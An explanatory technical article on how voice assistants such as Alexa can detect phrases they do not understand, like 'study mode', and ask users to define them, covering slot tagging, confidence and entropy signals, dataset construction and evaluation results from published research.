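# How an AI Assistant Can Detect What It Does Not Understand and Ask the User to Teach It

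## How a request can fail to be understood

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant are programs that carry out spoken requests, such as playing a song, setting a timer or dimming a lamp. Their designers prepare them for a large but finite set of actions, names and values, but people also use their own words for things. Someone who always works with the lamp half dimmed may call that setting "study mode", a name no designer could have entered in advance. When an assistant receives such a phrase, it can guess, give up, or ask the person what it means and store the answer for next time. Amazon calls this last option interactive teaching and announced it as an Alexa feature in September 2020.

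Amazon Science's *New Alexa features* gives the example of a customer who tells Alexa to "set the living room light to study mode". Alexa replies that it does not know the phrase and asks for an explanation. The customer answers loosely that they usually study at night with the light at half brightness. The software extracts "50% brightness" from that answer, stores it as the definition, and then applies it in the office as well as in the living room. A request can go wrong at several points between the spoken words and the change in the light, and what happens at those points determines whether the assistant asks for an explanation.

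### From speech to action

*Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes the chain of programs behind Alexa's "skills", the add-on applications that outside developers write for it. Speech recognition turns sound into text. Language understanding then identifies the intent of the utterance (one thing the user says), which is the action the user wants, and the slots, which are details of set types that the action needs. Kumar and colleagues liken the result to a function call in programming, with the intent as the function and the slots as its parameters. Slot resolution then matches the words in each slot (the slot value) to something the software already has on file. For example, a dictionary in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) maps "SF", "SFO" and "San Francisco" to one airport code. The finished request goes to the program that acts on it.

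For the lamp, the intent is to set a light, one slot value is "living room", another is "light", and the last is "study mode". Each stage has its own way of failing:

- **Speech recognition** may return "steady mode". Every later stage then works on the wrong words, and a question about "steady mode" would only puzzle the user.
- **Intent recognition** may take "study mode" for the name of a playlist and start some music.
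- **Slot labelling** may get the intent right and treat "study mode" as filler. The request that comes out has a room and a lamp but no setting, so the assistant might simply switch the lamp on. Jia, Heck and colleagues, in *Learning Concepts Through Conversations in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, saw their restaurant-booking system pass over unfamiliar words in just this way.
- **Slot resolution** may receive "study mode", correctly labelled as a setting, and find no such setting on file. This is the most useful failure of the lot, since the software has hold of the exact words it cannot interpret and has an idea of what kind of thing they stand for.
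- **Execution** may fail although the interpretation was correct. Ping, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Teaching for Conversational AI*, mention a request to set a light to "fifty degrees", which no explanation from the user will make possible.

A gap is a part of an utterance that the assistant cannot turn into something it can act on. The unknown phrase is the wording that contains the gap.

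*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) is one of the few studies to count these failures in ordinary use. The researchers placed 15 Amazon speakers in older adults' homes for four weeks, each beside a separate recorder that caught errors missing from the usual logs. Of 2,552 exchanges, 632 went wrong, about one in four. Bad transcription explains only 40 of these, so better speech recognition would have fixed a small part of the problem. In 204 cases Alexa transcribed the words correctly but misidentified the intent, and in another 130 it transcribed them correctly but gave a stock reply, "Sorry, I don't know about that." Retrying immediately fixed 35% of the transcription errors but only 10.8% of the stock replies, as one would expect if the trouble lay in what Alexa could interpret or do. Not all 130 stock replies were cases like "study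 mode", since many of the errors in the study involved factual questions, which failed 176 times out of 414.

### Labels, probabilities and scores

Most methods for finding unknown phrases build on the labelling stage. The standard labelling technique is BIO tagging, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, trace to Ramshaw and Marcus in 1995. Each word gets one label. B marks the first word of a phrase of interest, I marks each later word in the phrase, and O marks every word outside such phrases. The B and I labels also include the phrase's type, so *n* types need 2*n* + 1 labels. With three slot types, here named ROOM, DEVICE and SETTING, a tagger chooses among seven labels.

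| Word | Correct label | Label if the tagger passes over the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| set | O | O |
| the | O | O |
| living | B-ROOM | B-ROOM |
| room | I-ROOM | I-ROOM |
| light | B-DEVICE | B-DEVICE |
| to | O | O |
| study | B-SETTING | O |
| mode | I-SETTING | O |

The tagger arrives at a label by giving every candidate a score and converting the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

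p(label) = exp(score of that label) / sum of exp(score) over all labels

Suppose the scores for "study" are 2.0 for O, 1.5 for B-SETTING and 0.5 for B-ROOM, and the rest are too low to matter. The exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65, which makes the probabilities 55%, 33% and 12%. The tagger picks O, so the word drops out of the request. But 55% is a low probability for a top label, and a developer can treat that as a sign that the assistant may not understand the word. Alexa's teaching feature uses a similar signal. According to Amazon Science, low probabilities for the top-ranked slots mark an opportunity to learn. The signal is unreliable because softmax divides the full 100% among the existing labels, and a tagger can still put 95% on O for a phrase that was not in its training data.

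Another sign is an out-of-vocabulary word, which is one missing from the list that the developers compiled from their training data. Checking for such words would catch an invented name. It would probably miss "study mode", because a sizable list would contain both of these common words even if the assistant doesn't know what they mean together.

Newer taggers start from a pretrained encoder, which in work on teachable assistants is usually BERT, a neural network from Google. BERT is first trained on a large amount of ordinary text. Given a sentence, it outputs a vector (a list of numbers) for each word or piece of a word. The vector depends on the whole sentence, so "light" gets a different one in "living room light" than in "light lunch". Developers add a small layer that turns the vectors into label scores, then train the whole network on labelled requests. Ping and colleagues used this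 design for the part of Amazon's system that finds unknown phrases. It lets the tagger use context to label phrases it hasn't seen. Whatever follows "set the living room light to" is probably a setting, even if nobody has used the phrase before.

Researchers compare such systems by precision, recall and F1, and Hockenmaier's lecture slides for a course at the University of Illinois give the usual formulas. Say a test set contains 10 unknown phrases, and a program marks 8 phrases, of which 6 are right. Precision is the share of its marks that are right, 6/8 or 75%. Recall is the share of the unknown phrases that it found, 6/10 or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 67%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a program can't score well by marking only the few phrases it is most likely to get right. A program that marked a single phrase,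 correctly, would have 100% precision and 10% recall, but an F1 of only 18%. Phrase-level F1 is stricter because it counts a phrase as found only if its boundaries are exactly right. A program that marks "study" but leaves out "mode" has made one wrong mark and missed one phrase.

### Errors the system registers and errors it does not

*Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) distinguishes non-understandings, in which the system obtains no interpretation of what the user said, from misunderstandings, in which it obtains an incorrect one. The system can readily detect a non-understanding because it has no interpretation to work with. After a misunderstanding, it has an interpretation, just as it would if it had understood correctly, so it carries on without any sign of the error.

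Their data came from 46 people, mostly students and staff on a university campus, who used a telephone system called RoomLine to reserve conference rooms. Over 449 sessions, 17.0% of the users' turns ended in a non-understanding and 13.5% in a misunderstanding. To find out what each kind costs, Bohus and Rudnicky fitted an equation to a subset of the sessions that predicts whether the caller got a room. With N as the share of turns not understood and M as the share misunderstood, their coefficients give:

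P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(5.28 − 7.41 N − 16.62 M)))

The coefficient for misunderstandings is 2.24 times that for non-understandings. A session with 30% non-understandings and no misunderstandings has a predicted success rate of about 96%, compared with about 57% for a session with 30% misunderstandings and no non-understandings. The ratio comes from one booking system, and Bohus and Rudnicky expected it to vary from task to task. The finding that misunderstandings do more harm is easier to generalise, because a caller who hears that the system has not understood can do something about it. People do not reliably catch misunderstandings. In the 2024 home study, they visibly or audibly reacted to only 18.1% of the cases in which Alexa had mistaken their intent, so an assistant that waits for complaints will hear of few of its mistakes.

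Designers can trade one kind of error for the other. Jurafsky and Martin describe a common scheme that sets thresholds on the speech recogniser's confidence. The system rejects utterances below the lowest threshold, asks the user to confirm those above it, and goes ahead without checking when confidence is very high. RoomLine also rejected low-confidence interpretations, which raised non-understandings from 10.1% of turns to 17.2%. It had correctly understood about 40% of the utterances it rejected. Any assistant that asks when in doubt will likewise ask about some requests it had understood correctly.

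"Study mode" can cause either a non-understanding or a misunderstanding. If the tagger labels it as a setting and the lookup finds nothing, the result is a non-understanding confined to those two words. If the tagger misses it and the lamp comes on at full brightness, the result is a silent failure, a type of misunderstanding in which the assistant drops part of the request without telling the user. Much of the work on finding unknown phrases amounts to turning misunderstandings into non-understandings.

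Even then, the system has to diagnose the problem, and Bohus and Rudnicky observed that the means of doing so were largely missing. They traced 62% of RoomLine's non-understandings to speech recognition. Others came from requests the system could not handle, such as a room for "Monday or Tuesday", or from wording it did not cover. RoomLine accepted "cancel" and "delete" for a reservation, but not "erase". This last case resembles "study mode" because the caller could have resolved it with a single word. Speech recognition is no longer as dominant a cause. The home study attributed 154 errors to it and 406 to what Alexa did with speech it had captured accurately.

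### What the assistant can do next

When an assistant doesn't understand a request, the simplest reply is to say so. Ping and colleagues quote the typical form, "Sorry I don't know that". This is honest, and the user can rephrase, but the reply doesn't indicate which words caused the failure, and the same request will fail again next time.

When an assistant doesn't understand part of a request, acting on a guess can be worse than not acting. *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants* (2023) collects replies to requests that were partly unintelligible. In one case, a user asked Google Assistant for directions to a street whose name was unclear, and it offered directions to the user's home. In another, Siri ran a web search on whatever it had extracted from the question.

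Asking the user to repeat a request helps when noise drowned it out, but not when the assistant doesn't know a phrase, because the user will say the same words again. Bohus and Rudnicky compared ten ways for RoomLine, a room-booking system, to respond when it failed to understand a caller. The system chose among them at random, and a failure counted as recovered if it correctly understood the caller's next turn. Asking the caller to repeat led to recovery 33.7% of the time, asking them to rephrase 48.6%, and moving on to a different question 64.4%, the highest rate of the ten. This last figure overstates how well moving on works, because the measure ignores whether the system ever resolved what it had missed. A room-booking system can often reach the same goal through other questions. An assistant asked to put a lamp in "study mode" has no such alternative, so moving on would leave the request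 unfulfilled.

A clarification question is any question that asks the user to settle what a request means. Siri used one when it could not make out a name after "call" and asked whom the user would like to call. Asking "What brightness would you like?" about the lamp would get the light right once, but the assistant still would not know what "study mode" means. A teaching question asks about the phrase itself. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a user wants to book a table on "Alice's birthday." The system asks for a definition, learns that it is March 9, and completes the booking. General training data could not have provided that date. Nor could it have provided the meaning of "Rohit's reading mode," the example that Rohit Prasad, then Alexa's head scientist, used when he presented the feature in Amazon (2020). The phrase means 40% brightness, and Alexa keeps that definition for his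 account alone.

Asking the user to teach the assistant a phrase takes at least one more exchange, and it irritates a user who has already said "never mind". The teaching is wasted if the recogniser transcribed the phrase incorrectly. The benefit comes mainly from reuse, so asking may not be worthwhile for a phrase the user will never say again.

### Assistants built on language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has no fixed list of slots to fill. It generates text using patterns learned from a large body of writing. When it controls a lamp, that text includes a command for the lamp's software, perhaps with a number for the brightness, and the model can produce that number as easily for "study mode" as for "eighty percent". Amazon (2023) presented this flexibility as a selling point of its language-model Alexa, which was supposed to infer what customers meant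 when their words matched no device name. People often want this kind of inference, as when someone says that the room is too bright and wants the lights dimmed without any follow-up questions.

A guess at what "study mode" means may be sensible but still wrong for this user, who wants 50%. In the older design, a developer could program the system to ask a question whenever a lookup failed. A language model can give a fluent answer whether or not it has understood the request, so Bohus and Rudnicky's premise that a system can always detect its own failure to understand no longer holds. The developer has to get that signal another way, by training the model to ask, instructing it to ask, or adding a separate check.

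Both designs follow the same steps. The assistant first has to identify the phrase it doesn't understand, which for the lamp is exactly "study mode". It then decides whether to ask, since there are some gaps no user can fill. If it asks, the question should name the phrase and be easy to answer in a few words. The assistant then extracts "50% brightness" from the answer, however the user words it, carries out the original request and stores the definition. Finally, the developers test the whole exchange, including whether the lamp goes to 50% the next time somebody asks for study mode.

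## Collecting and labelling phrases the assistant does not know

To test whether an assistant notices phrases like "study mode", developers need requests that contain them. With enough of these requests, they can also train the assistant. Such phrases are hard to collect because, like "Alice's birthday", they differ from user to user. Jia and colleagues give other examples, such as "near my parents' house", "after soccer practice" and "the end of the semester". Developers can pay strangers to ask for a table at 7 pm in many ways, but without real users they will struggle to cover the range of private names people use. Researchers have mostly worked with substitutes, which they build in three main ways.

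### Requests written to order

Jia and colleagues built their 2017 dataset around restaurant booking. A program picked one to three slots at random, such as the date or the number of people, and drew a value for each from a prepared list. Two crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) each wrote three different requests using those values. Other workers highlighted the words that belonged to each slot, which also helped to remove bad requests. If a value was personal, the program put the highlighted words into a question, such as "Can you define 'Alice's birthday'?", and further workers answered it. These workers could not know the date, so their instructions included one.

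| Requests | Training | Development | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,534 | 219 | 440 | 2,193 |
| Personalised | 0 | 178 | 416 | 594 |

The development set is for adjusting the system before the final test. Because each personalised request has several recorded answers, the 594 requests produce 1,281 development conversations and 3,014 test conversations. Jia and colleagues kept personalised phrases out of the training set because a developer would have none before releasing a product.

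The prepared list limits the variety of phrases. Shen, Chen and Jin (2020), in *Modeling Token-level Uncertainty to Learn Unknown Concepts in SLU* (spoken language understanding), counted only 140 different phrases in the 594 requests. Many of these phrases occur in both the development and the test set. When Jia and colleagues let their system look up phrases from the development set instead of asking about them, its questions per test conversation fell from 1.20 to 0.66. A model trained on the development set therefore gets part of its test score from phrases it has memorized.

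People also word things differently when they are asked to write them. Herzig and Berant (2019), in *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*, examined a similar procedure, in which workers reword stilted sentences generated by a program. Given "river that traverses california and that has the largest length", a worker wrote "What river that traverses California has the largest length?", whereas a real user had asked for the longest river in California.

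To measure the effect, Herzig and Berant had 12 graduate students reword the meanings of real questions about geography and research papers, then trained the same model on either the real questions or the rewordings. On real test questions about geography, accuracy was 86.3% after training on real questions and 77.7% after training on rewordings. For papers, the figures were 83.4% and 73.5%. The gap appeared even though the students were told to depart from the prompt. Generating the meanings automatically caused a separate problem. Of the 100 geography questions they inspected, 31 were ones a user was unlikely to ask. The restaurant workers saw slot values instead of full sentences, so they had less to copy, which may have made their requests more natural.

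The answers are probably also too helpful. Jia and colleagues point out that a worker whose instructions contain the answer may give it even when the system's question makes no sense.

### New names in existing sentences

Shen and colleagues started with two public collections that already had slot labels, Snips, which contains commands for a voice assistant, and ATIS, which contains spoken flight enquiries. They estimated that Snips covers less than 0.01% of the values that exist for its slots, so they asked crowd workers for new ones. For personal slots such as playlist names, workers could invent any value. For public names such as movie titles, a second group of workers picked the correct ones from lists of 50, and the researchers used ten items that experts had already marked to judge which of these workers to trust.

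Shen and colleagues then substituted the new names into the original test requests. The resulting Snips test set has 4,816 requests with 536 new names, and the ATIS set has 1,487 requests with 242. This takes little work and gives far more variety than the restaurant data, but it reuses the sentences around the names. The original Snips test set has only 700 requests, so each appears about seven times on average with different names. People who use a private name may also phrase the rest of the request differently, and substitution can't capture that.

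Many of these names also need less explanation than "study mode". In Shen and colleagues' example, the assistant asks what "Mario's Italiano" is, and the user answers that it is a restaurant name. The assistant can then search for the restaurant. Learning that "study mode" is a brightness setting would not be enough, because the assistant would still need the number. Shen and colleagues' scoring reflects this difference by also counting a new name as a success if the tagger gives it the right slot label without flagging it as unknown. That is reasonable for a restaurant, but the right label is not sufficient for "study mode".

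### Hiding a whole slot type

A third method needs no new phrases. In *Novel Slot Detection*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2021) chose some slot types in Snips and ATIS at random and withheld their labels from training. The program then had to mark phrases of those types in the test set as unknown. If "album" is hidden, the developers have to decide how to treat a training request such as "play is this my world by leo arnaud", in which "is this my world" is the album and "leo arnaud" is an artist the tagger should still learn to recognise. Wu and colleagues compared three treatments, and the table gives their results on Snips with 5% of slot types hidden. Span F1 is another name for phrase-level F1.

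| Treatment | Training request | Labels in training | Span F1, hidden types | Span F1, known types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | play is this my world by leo arnaud | O for the first six words, then B-artist, I-artist | 1.93 | 94.52 |
| Mask | play (four masked words) by leo arnaud | the same | 23.10 | 90.08 |
| Remove | none, since the whole request is deleted | none | 31.67 | 93.10 |

Replace is almost useless for finding unknown phrases, but a team that checked only the known types would choose it because it has the best score on them.

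The drawbacks of Remove grow with the number of hidden types. With 15% hidden, it deletes 28.7% of the training requests, and F1 on known types falls to 90.18. The share of test words that never occur in training also rises from 5.95% to 8.51%, which may make the hidden phrases a little easier to spot. Wu and colleagues still prefer Remove, arguing that new kinds of phrase appear only after a product is in use.

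Scores on such data depend heavily on which types are hidden. Span F1 was 15.85 with only "city" hidden and 10.83 with only "state" hidden. It rose to 27.14 with both hidden, because the tagger could no longer confuse the two. In *Actively Discovering New Slots for Task-oriented Conversation*, a different group (Wu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) criticised the whole set-up as simulated and oversimplified.

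The example from 2021 also fits teachable assistants poorly. An assistant with no slot for albums probably can't do anything with one, however well the user explains it. In that example, the assistant gives a fallback reply and its developers add the missing feature later. "Study mode" is a new value for a slot the assistant already has, so the user can teach the assistant what it means right away.

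### Why the label O teaches a tagger to ignore a phrase

Replace fails because of the way a tagger learns. For each training word, the loss is −log p(correct label), and training changes the scores to reduce it. The change to each label's score is proportional to:

(1 if the label is the correct one, otherwise 0) − p(label)

The tagger described earlier gave "study" a 55% probability of O, 33% of B-SETTING and 12% of B-ROOM. If the annotator labelled the word B-SETTING, training raises the score for that label in proportion to 0.67 and lowers the score for O in proportion to 0.55. If the annotator labelled it O, training raises the score for O in proportion to 0.45 and lowers the score for B-SETTING in proportion to 0.33. After enough examples labelled O, the probability of O approaches 100% and is no longer low enough that it might prompt a question.

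The effect spreads to other phrases because the tagger also learns from context. From the Replace version of the music request, it learns that words between "play" and "by" are filler. Mask hides the words but leaves the same context with the same O labels, and Wu and colleagues say this is why Mask scores lower than Remove.

Li, Liu and Shi (2020) separated the harm of wrong labels from the harm of having fewer examples in *Empirical Analysis of Unlabeled Entity Problem in Named Entity Recognition*. They deleted name labels at random from well-labelled text, which left those names labelled O (not a name). A BERT tagger's F1 was 90.71 with 10% of the labels deleted and 63.84 with 60% deleted. They also trained versions that skipped the affected words when calculating the loss. These versions had just as few labelled names to learn from but received no false O labels, and their scores declined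 much more slowly, so most of the damage came from the false labels.

Their remedy is to train on only a small random sample of the unlabelled phrases as negative examples. The eight-word music request contains 36 possible phrases of one or more consecutive words, of which 35 are unlabelled and one is the labelled artist. Their method would sample three of the 35, so the album title has about a 9% chance of serving as a negative example. With 60% of labels missing, this kept F1 at 87.65. The method works when other names of the same type still have labels. Replace removes every label for the hidden type, so sampling would reduce how often the tagger trains on album titles as negative examples, but the tagger would still have no labelled album titles to learn from.

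A team can create Replace data by accident if it trains on logged requests that annotators labelled before anyone had thought of private phrases. Those requests may already contain "study mode", labelled O.

### Where a phrase begins and ends

Annotators also disagree about where phrases begin and end. Jia and colleagues attributed many of their tagger's errors on ordinary requests to inconsistent labels, which sometimes covered "at 7pm" and sometimes only "7pm". Ping and colleagues, testing Amazon's models on the same data, found both "lunch" and "after lunch" marked as the unknown phrase. When their software extracted definitions from users' answers, nearly half of its errors were mismatches over a preposition, such as "Sept 15" versus "on Sept 15".

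These mismatches lower phrase-level F1, which requires exact boundaries. Suppose a program finds all ten unknown phrases in a test set, but in two of them it leaves out a preposition that the annotators included. Precision and recall are both 8/10, so F1 is 80%, even though the missing prepositions matter little. Scoring individual words penalizes such mismatches less. On the Snips data with 5% of types hidden, Remove's F1 rises from 31.67 for exact phrases to 46.97 for words.

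Inconsistent labels in the training data also do harm. In *Inconsistencies in Crowdsourced Slot-Filling Annotations*, Larson, Cheung and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers to label about 500 requests in each of three subjects, without telling them exactly where a slot should begin and end. For example, in "to my checking account please", a worker could reasonably leave "my", "account" or both out of the slot. The researchers then corrected the labels by hand, trained taggers on each version, and tested them all on consistent labels.

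| Subject | Requests with inconsistent boundaries | F1, raw labels | F1, boundaries corrected | F1, all labels corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 9.4% | 83% | 86% | 95% |
| Companies | 35.2% | 51% | 57% | 90% |
| Flights | 25.4% | 77% | 87% | 94% |

Wrong phrase boundaries were the most common problem in every subject, but correcting them recovered most of the loss only for flights. The next most common problem was a phrase the worker had failed to label, which left it wrongly marked O.

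The team has to decide how much of a phrase to mark before labelling starts, and the choice affects what the assistant learns. If the marked phrase is "lunch" and the user defines it as 12:30, the assistant can also interpret "before lunch", which it couldn't do if the marked phrase were "after lunch". Marking the shortest phrase that needs the user's explanation therefore makes the definition more reusable. For existing labelled data, Larson and colleagues wrote a checker that flags words just outside a labelled phrase if they occur inside similar phrases elsewhere, and proposes whichever version is more common. It caught 69% to 96% of the boundary problems, depending on the subject.

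### What to collect

The first data to collect should be real requests, even unlabelled ones. They can come from query logs or from people trying out a prototype. Herzig and Berant had workers match real questions to candidate meanings instead of writing new questions, and average accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 51.3% for the rewording method. Labelling every request is expensive, so Wu, Dai and colleagues extract candidate phrases automatically and send annotators those that have the least certain model predictions and differ most from one another.

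The team should store each request with what the assistant knew about the user at the time, because otherwise an annotator can't tell whether the assistant knew a phrase. For example, the assistant doesn't need to ask about "Alice's birthday" if the date is in the user's contacts. *PRESTO* (2023), a public collection of more than 550,000 conversations with virtual assistants, includes this kind of context, such as the user's contacts and lists. The team should also record users' explanations in their own words, and keep any phrase in the test set out of the training set.

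Language models can now add to such data cheaply. *PEC-Home* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write 1,780 smart-home dialogues in which a user's commands become shorter as the assistant grows familiar. Human checkers found that 94.5% of a sample met the requirements. But the researchers chose the rules for shortening the commands, which leave out the room, the action or the setting. Real users also coin names, and dialogues generated this way won't show which ones.

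Finally, the data need plenty of requests that the assistant should handle without asking a question. On ordinary restaurant requests, Jia and colleagues' system asked 0.38 questions per conversation when it should have asked none, largely because its hand-written rules could not interpret some ordinary values. Ping and colleagues found that the 2017 data lacked difficult cases, such as a user breaking off mid-request, and collected their own data.

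The collection needs borderline cases as well as obvious ones. He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, assembled 1,071 ambiguous questions, 2,000 plainly clear ones and 821 that look ambiguous but are clear from the conversation, such as a question about "this division" from someone who has just named the division they work in. They found many of the last group by asking a language model to write ambiguous questions and having people pick out the ones that were actually clear. When they left this group out of training, accuracy on borderline cases fell sharply. For the lamp, the equivalents would include "reading mode" when the manufacturer has already defined it, and "study mode" from a user who explained it last week. These requests are also the hardest to label, so more than one person should label them. Two annotators disagreed on only 4 of 80 sampled questions,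 but all four were among the 20 that merely looked ambiguous.

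## Flagging unknown phrases when training contained none

A detector built before release has no private phrases like "study mode" to learn from, so it must rely on indirect signs, such as a low probability for the top label or a word in a role it never had in training.

### The 2017 procedure

Jia and colleagues started with a tagger trained only on their ordinary restaurant requests. The tagger is a recurrent neural network that reads the sentence word by word in both directions, then gives label probabilities for each word separately. A second program uses hand-written patterns and word lists to convert slot values such as "7pm" into a form the booking software accepts.

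The simplest detector, the naive baseline, flags a phrase only if the tagger has labelled it as a slot and the conversion fails. This misses every private phrase that the tagger labels O. There are many of these, as the tagger's F1 for slots was 80.2 on ordinary requests and 48.9 on personalised ones. The full procedure therefore adds several checks.

1. Flag every phrase that the baseline flags.
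2. Flag a word if the probability of its top label is below 0.7.
3. Flag a word if the tagger labels it O but it never had that label in the training data.
4. Flag a word with an I label if no B label for the same slot type comes before it.
5. From each flagged word, climb the sentence's dependency tree to the head of the noun phrase, then mark the head and everything below it.
6. Join adjacent marked words into phrases and ask the user to define each one.

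A program called a parser produces a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it modifies. The climb up the tree follows only the links for compound nouns, adjectives and possessives.

Suppose steps 1 to 4 flag only "brother's" in "Book a table on my brother's next birthday". A question about that word alone would confuse the user. In the tree, a possessive link attaches "brother" to "birthday", so the program climbs to "birthday". It stops there because a different kind of link attaches "birthday" to the rest of the sentence. The program then marks "birthday" and the words below it ("next", "brother" and "my"), and asks about "my brother's next birthday". The preposition "on" also hangs from "birthday" in this style of tree, but Jia and colleagues leave it unmarked in their example. Anyone who implements the rule as written will need an exception for leading prepositions.

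The word list in step 3 is shorter than a list of all training words, so the check can catch more phrases, such as "study mode". If "study" occurs in training only as the name of a room, as in "turn off the light in the study", it never has the label O there, so the check is triggered when the tagger labels it O in "study mode". Once the training data include a request like "remind me to study", the check no longer catches "study mode".

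Jia and colleagues tested combinations of these signals on their 416 personalised test requests. "Confidence" is step 2, "vocabulary" step 3 and "syntax" step 5.

| Signals | Word precision | Word recall | Word F1 | Phrase precision | Phrase recall | Phrase F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | 73.4 | 46.4 | 56.8 | 28.7 | 27.3 | 28.0 |
| Confidence | 73.3 | 60.2 | 66.1 | 29.6 | 32.4 | 31.0 |
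| Vocabulary | 77.2 | 72.9 | 75.0 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 34.0 |
| Confidence + vocabulary | 75.5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 34.6 |
| Confidence + syntax | 69.9 | 77.2 | 73.3 | 41.1 | 39.6 | 40.3 |
| Vocabulary + syntax | 71.5 | 87.1 | 78.6 | 35.1 | 38.9 | 36.9 |
| All three | 70.0 | 88.5 | 78.1 | 36.1 | 40.0 | 37.9 |

They judged that confidence added little to vocabulary, and used vocabulary plus syntax in the rest of their experiments. That combination has the best word F1, but the assistant quotes whole phrases to the user, and confidence plus syntax scores higher on those (40.3 against 36.9).

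### Most of the words, fewer than half of the phrases

With all three signals, the procedure finds 88.5% of the unknown words but only 40.0% of the unknown phrases. Part of the difference arises because finding a phrase requires finding every word in it. Shen and colleagues count an average of 3.67 words per phrase in this dataset. If the missed words fell at random, the chance of finding every word in an average phrase would be 0.885^3.67, or about 64%.

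Extra words account for much of the rest. Word precision is 70.0%, so three in ten marked words lie outside any unknown phrase. One extra word at the edge, such as the "on" in "on my brother's next birthday", is enough to prevent a match. Leaving out a middle word such as "next" is worse because it splits the phrase in two. That counts as two wrong marks and one miss, and the user gets two odd questions.

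This also explains why the vocabulary check helps much more with words than with phrases. Adding it to confidence plus syntax raises word recall by 11.3 points but phrase recall by only 0.4, and it lowers phrase precision by 5.0 points. Each additional flag can start a climb, and a climb from a harmless word marks a whole harmless noun phrase.

A low phrase score overstates the trouble for users, who can answer a question about "on my brother's next birthday" well enough.

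### Why softmax confidence misleads

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 3, 0 and 0 produce the same probabilities as scores of 103, 100 and 100. The top probability therefore measures how far one label's score is above the others, not whether the word resembles anything in the training data.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input, which moves it away from everything in training, drives a ReLU network's confidence toward 100%. A ReLU network is a common type of neural network that divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes its scores by a linear formula within each region. As an input vector is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays inside one region, and from there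 the gap between the top score and the next grows in proportion to the multiplier. With two labels, a gap of 1 gives the leader 73%, a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the scores by a constant, only postpones this rise in confidence.

The proof does not apply directly to taggers, because it assumes a pure ReLU network whose inputs can lie arbitrarily far from the training data. Word vectors come from a fixed table, and neither the 2017 tagger nor BERT is a pure ReLU network. Still, the proof shows why a high probability is weak evidence of familiarity. Shen and colleagues add that the rest of the sentence, as well as the word itself, can make a tagger overconfident. In "set the living room light to study mode", six familiar words precede the unfamiliar phrase "study mode".

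Hein and colleagues also analysed networks whose scores shrink with distance from the training examples. For inputs far from the training data, these networks give every label nearly the same probability, as they should. Distance-based detectors use the same idea.

### Entropy of a Dirichlet distribution

Shen and colleagues looked for a better uncertainty score in the numbers a tagger already computes. They take the exponential of each label's score, as softmax does, but treat the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. This distribution assigns a density to every possible set of label probabilities, such as "90% O, 5% B-ROOM, 5% B-SETTING". Its parameters, α₁ to α_K for the K labels, are called concentration parameters, and you can read each one as the amount of evidence for its label. Their sum is α₀.

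The average probability of label *i* under this distribution is αᵢ/α₀, which is exactly the softmax probability, so the tagger's labels stay the same. The gain is that α₀, which softmax divides away, now contributes to the uncertainty score. That score is the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is:

H(α) = log B(α) + (α₀ − K) ψ(α₀) − Σ (αᵢ − 1) ψ(αᵢ)

Here B(α) is the product of all the Γ(αᵢ), divided by Γ(α₀). Γ extends the factorial, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for positive whole numbers, and ψ is the derivative of log Γ.

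Suppose there are three labels, and a confidently labeled word has scores of 3, 0 and 0. Its concentrations are then about 20, 1 and 1, which add up to 22.

- log B = log(19!/21!) = −log 420 = −6.04
- The other two terms combine to 19 × (ψ(22) − ψ(20)) = 19 × (1/20 + 1/21) = 1.85
- H = −6.04 + 1.85 = −4.19

An uncertain word with scores of 0, 0 and 0 has concentrations of 1, 1 and 1. Here log B = log(1/2) = −0.69 and the other terms are zero, so H = −0.69. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, so only the order of the values matters. The word "study" from the first section, with scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, has an entropy of −1.93, between those of the confident and uncertain words. A threshold of −3 would flag "study" and the uncertain word but not the confident one.

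A weakness of the raw score is that the entropy depends on the overall level of the label scores, which ordinary training does not constrain. Adding the same constant to every label's score leaves the softmax probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. For example, subtracting 2.3 from each of the uncertain word's scores lowers its concentrations to about 0.1. The probabilities are still one third each, but the entropy is now about −13, far below that of the confident word. Concentrations below 1 push the distribution towards the extremes, where one label has almost all the probability, and the formula counts this as certainty. Shen and colleagues also found the raw score erratic, but they attributed this to training on ordinary requests alone.

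Their remedy is a calibration matrix W, a K × K table of non-negative numbers that the network learns together with its other parameters. The matrix reduces the concentrations from α to α − Wα. Training aims for both correct labels and high entropy for the reduced concentrations. A cap keeps the largest reduction below 10% of the largest concentration, so for concentrations of 20, 1 and 1, every reduction must be less than 2. This is meant to widen the difference in entropy between familiar and unfamiliar words. Training includes no unfamiliar phrases, so only the test can show whether the method works.

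The threshold can also be set without any unfamiliar phrases. Shen and colleagues set it at the point where flagging lowers slot F1 on ordinary requests by about one point, and any team can do the same. The table gives their F1 for new phrases on the restaurant data and on versions of Snips and ATIS with new names substituted.

| Signals | Restaurant | Snips | ATIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 32.20 | 52.39 | 45.78 |
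| Confidence + syntax | 40.35 | 52.56 | 45.98 |
| Entropy + syntax | 45.39 | 56.07 | 48.64 |
| Calibrated confidence + syntax | 48.40 | 56.22 | 47.01 |
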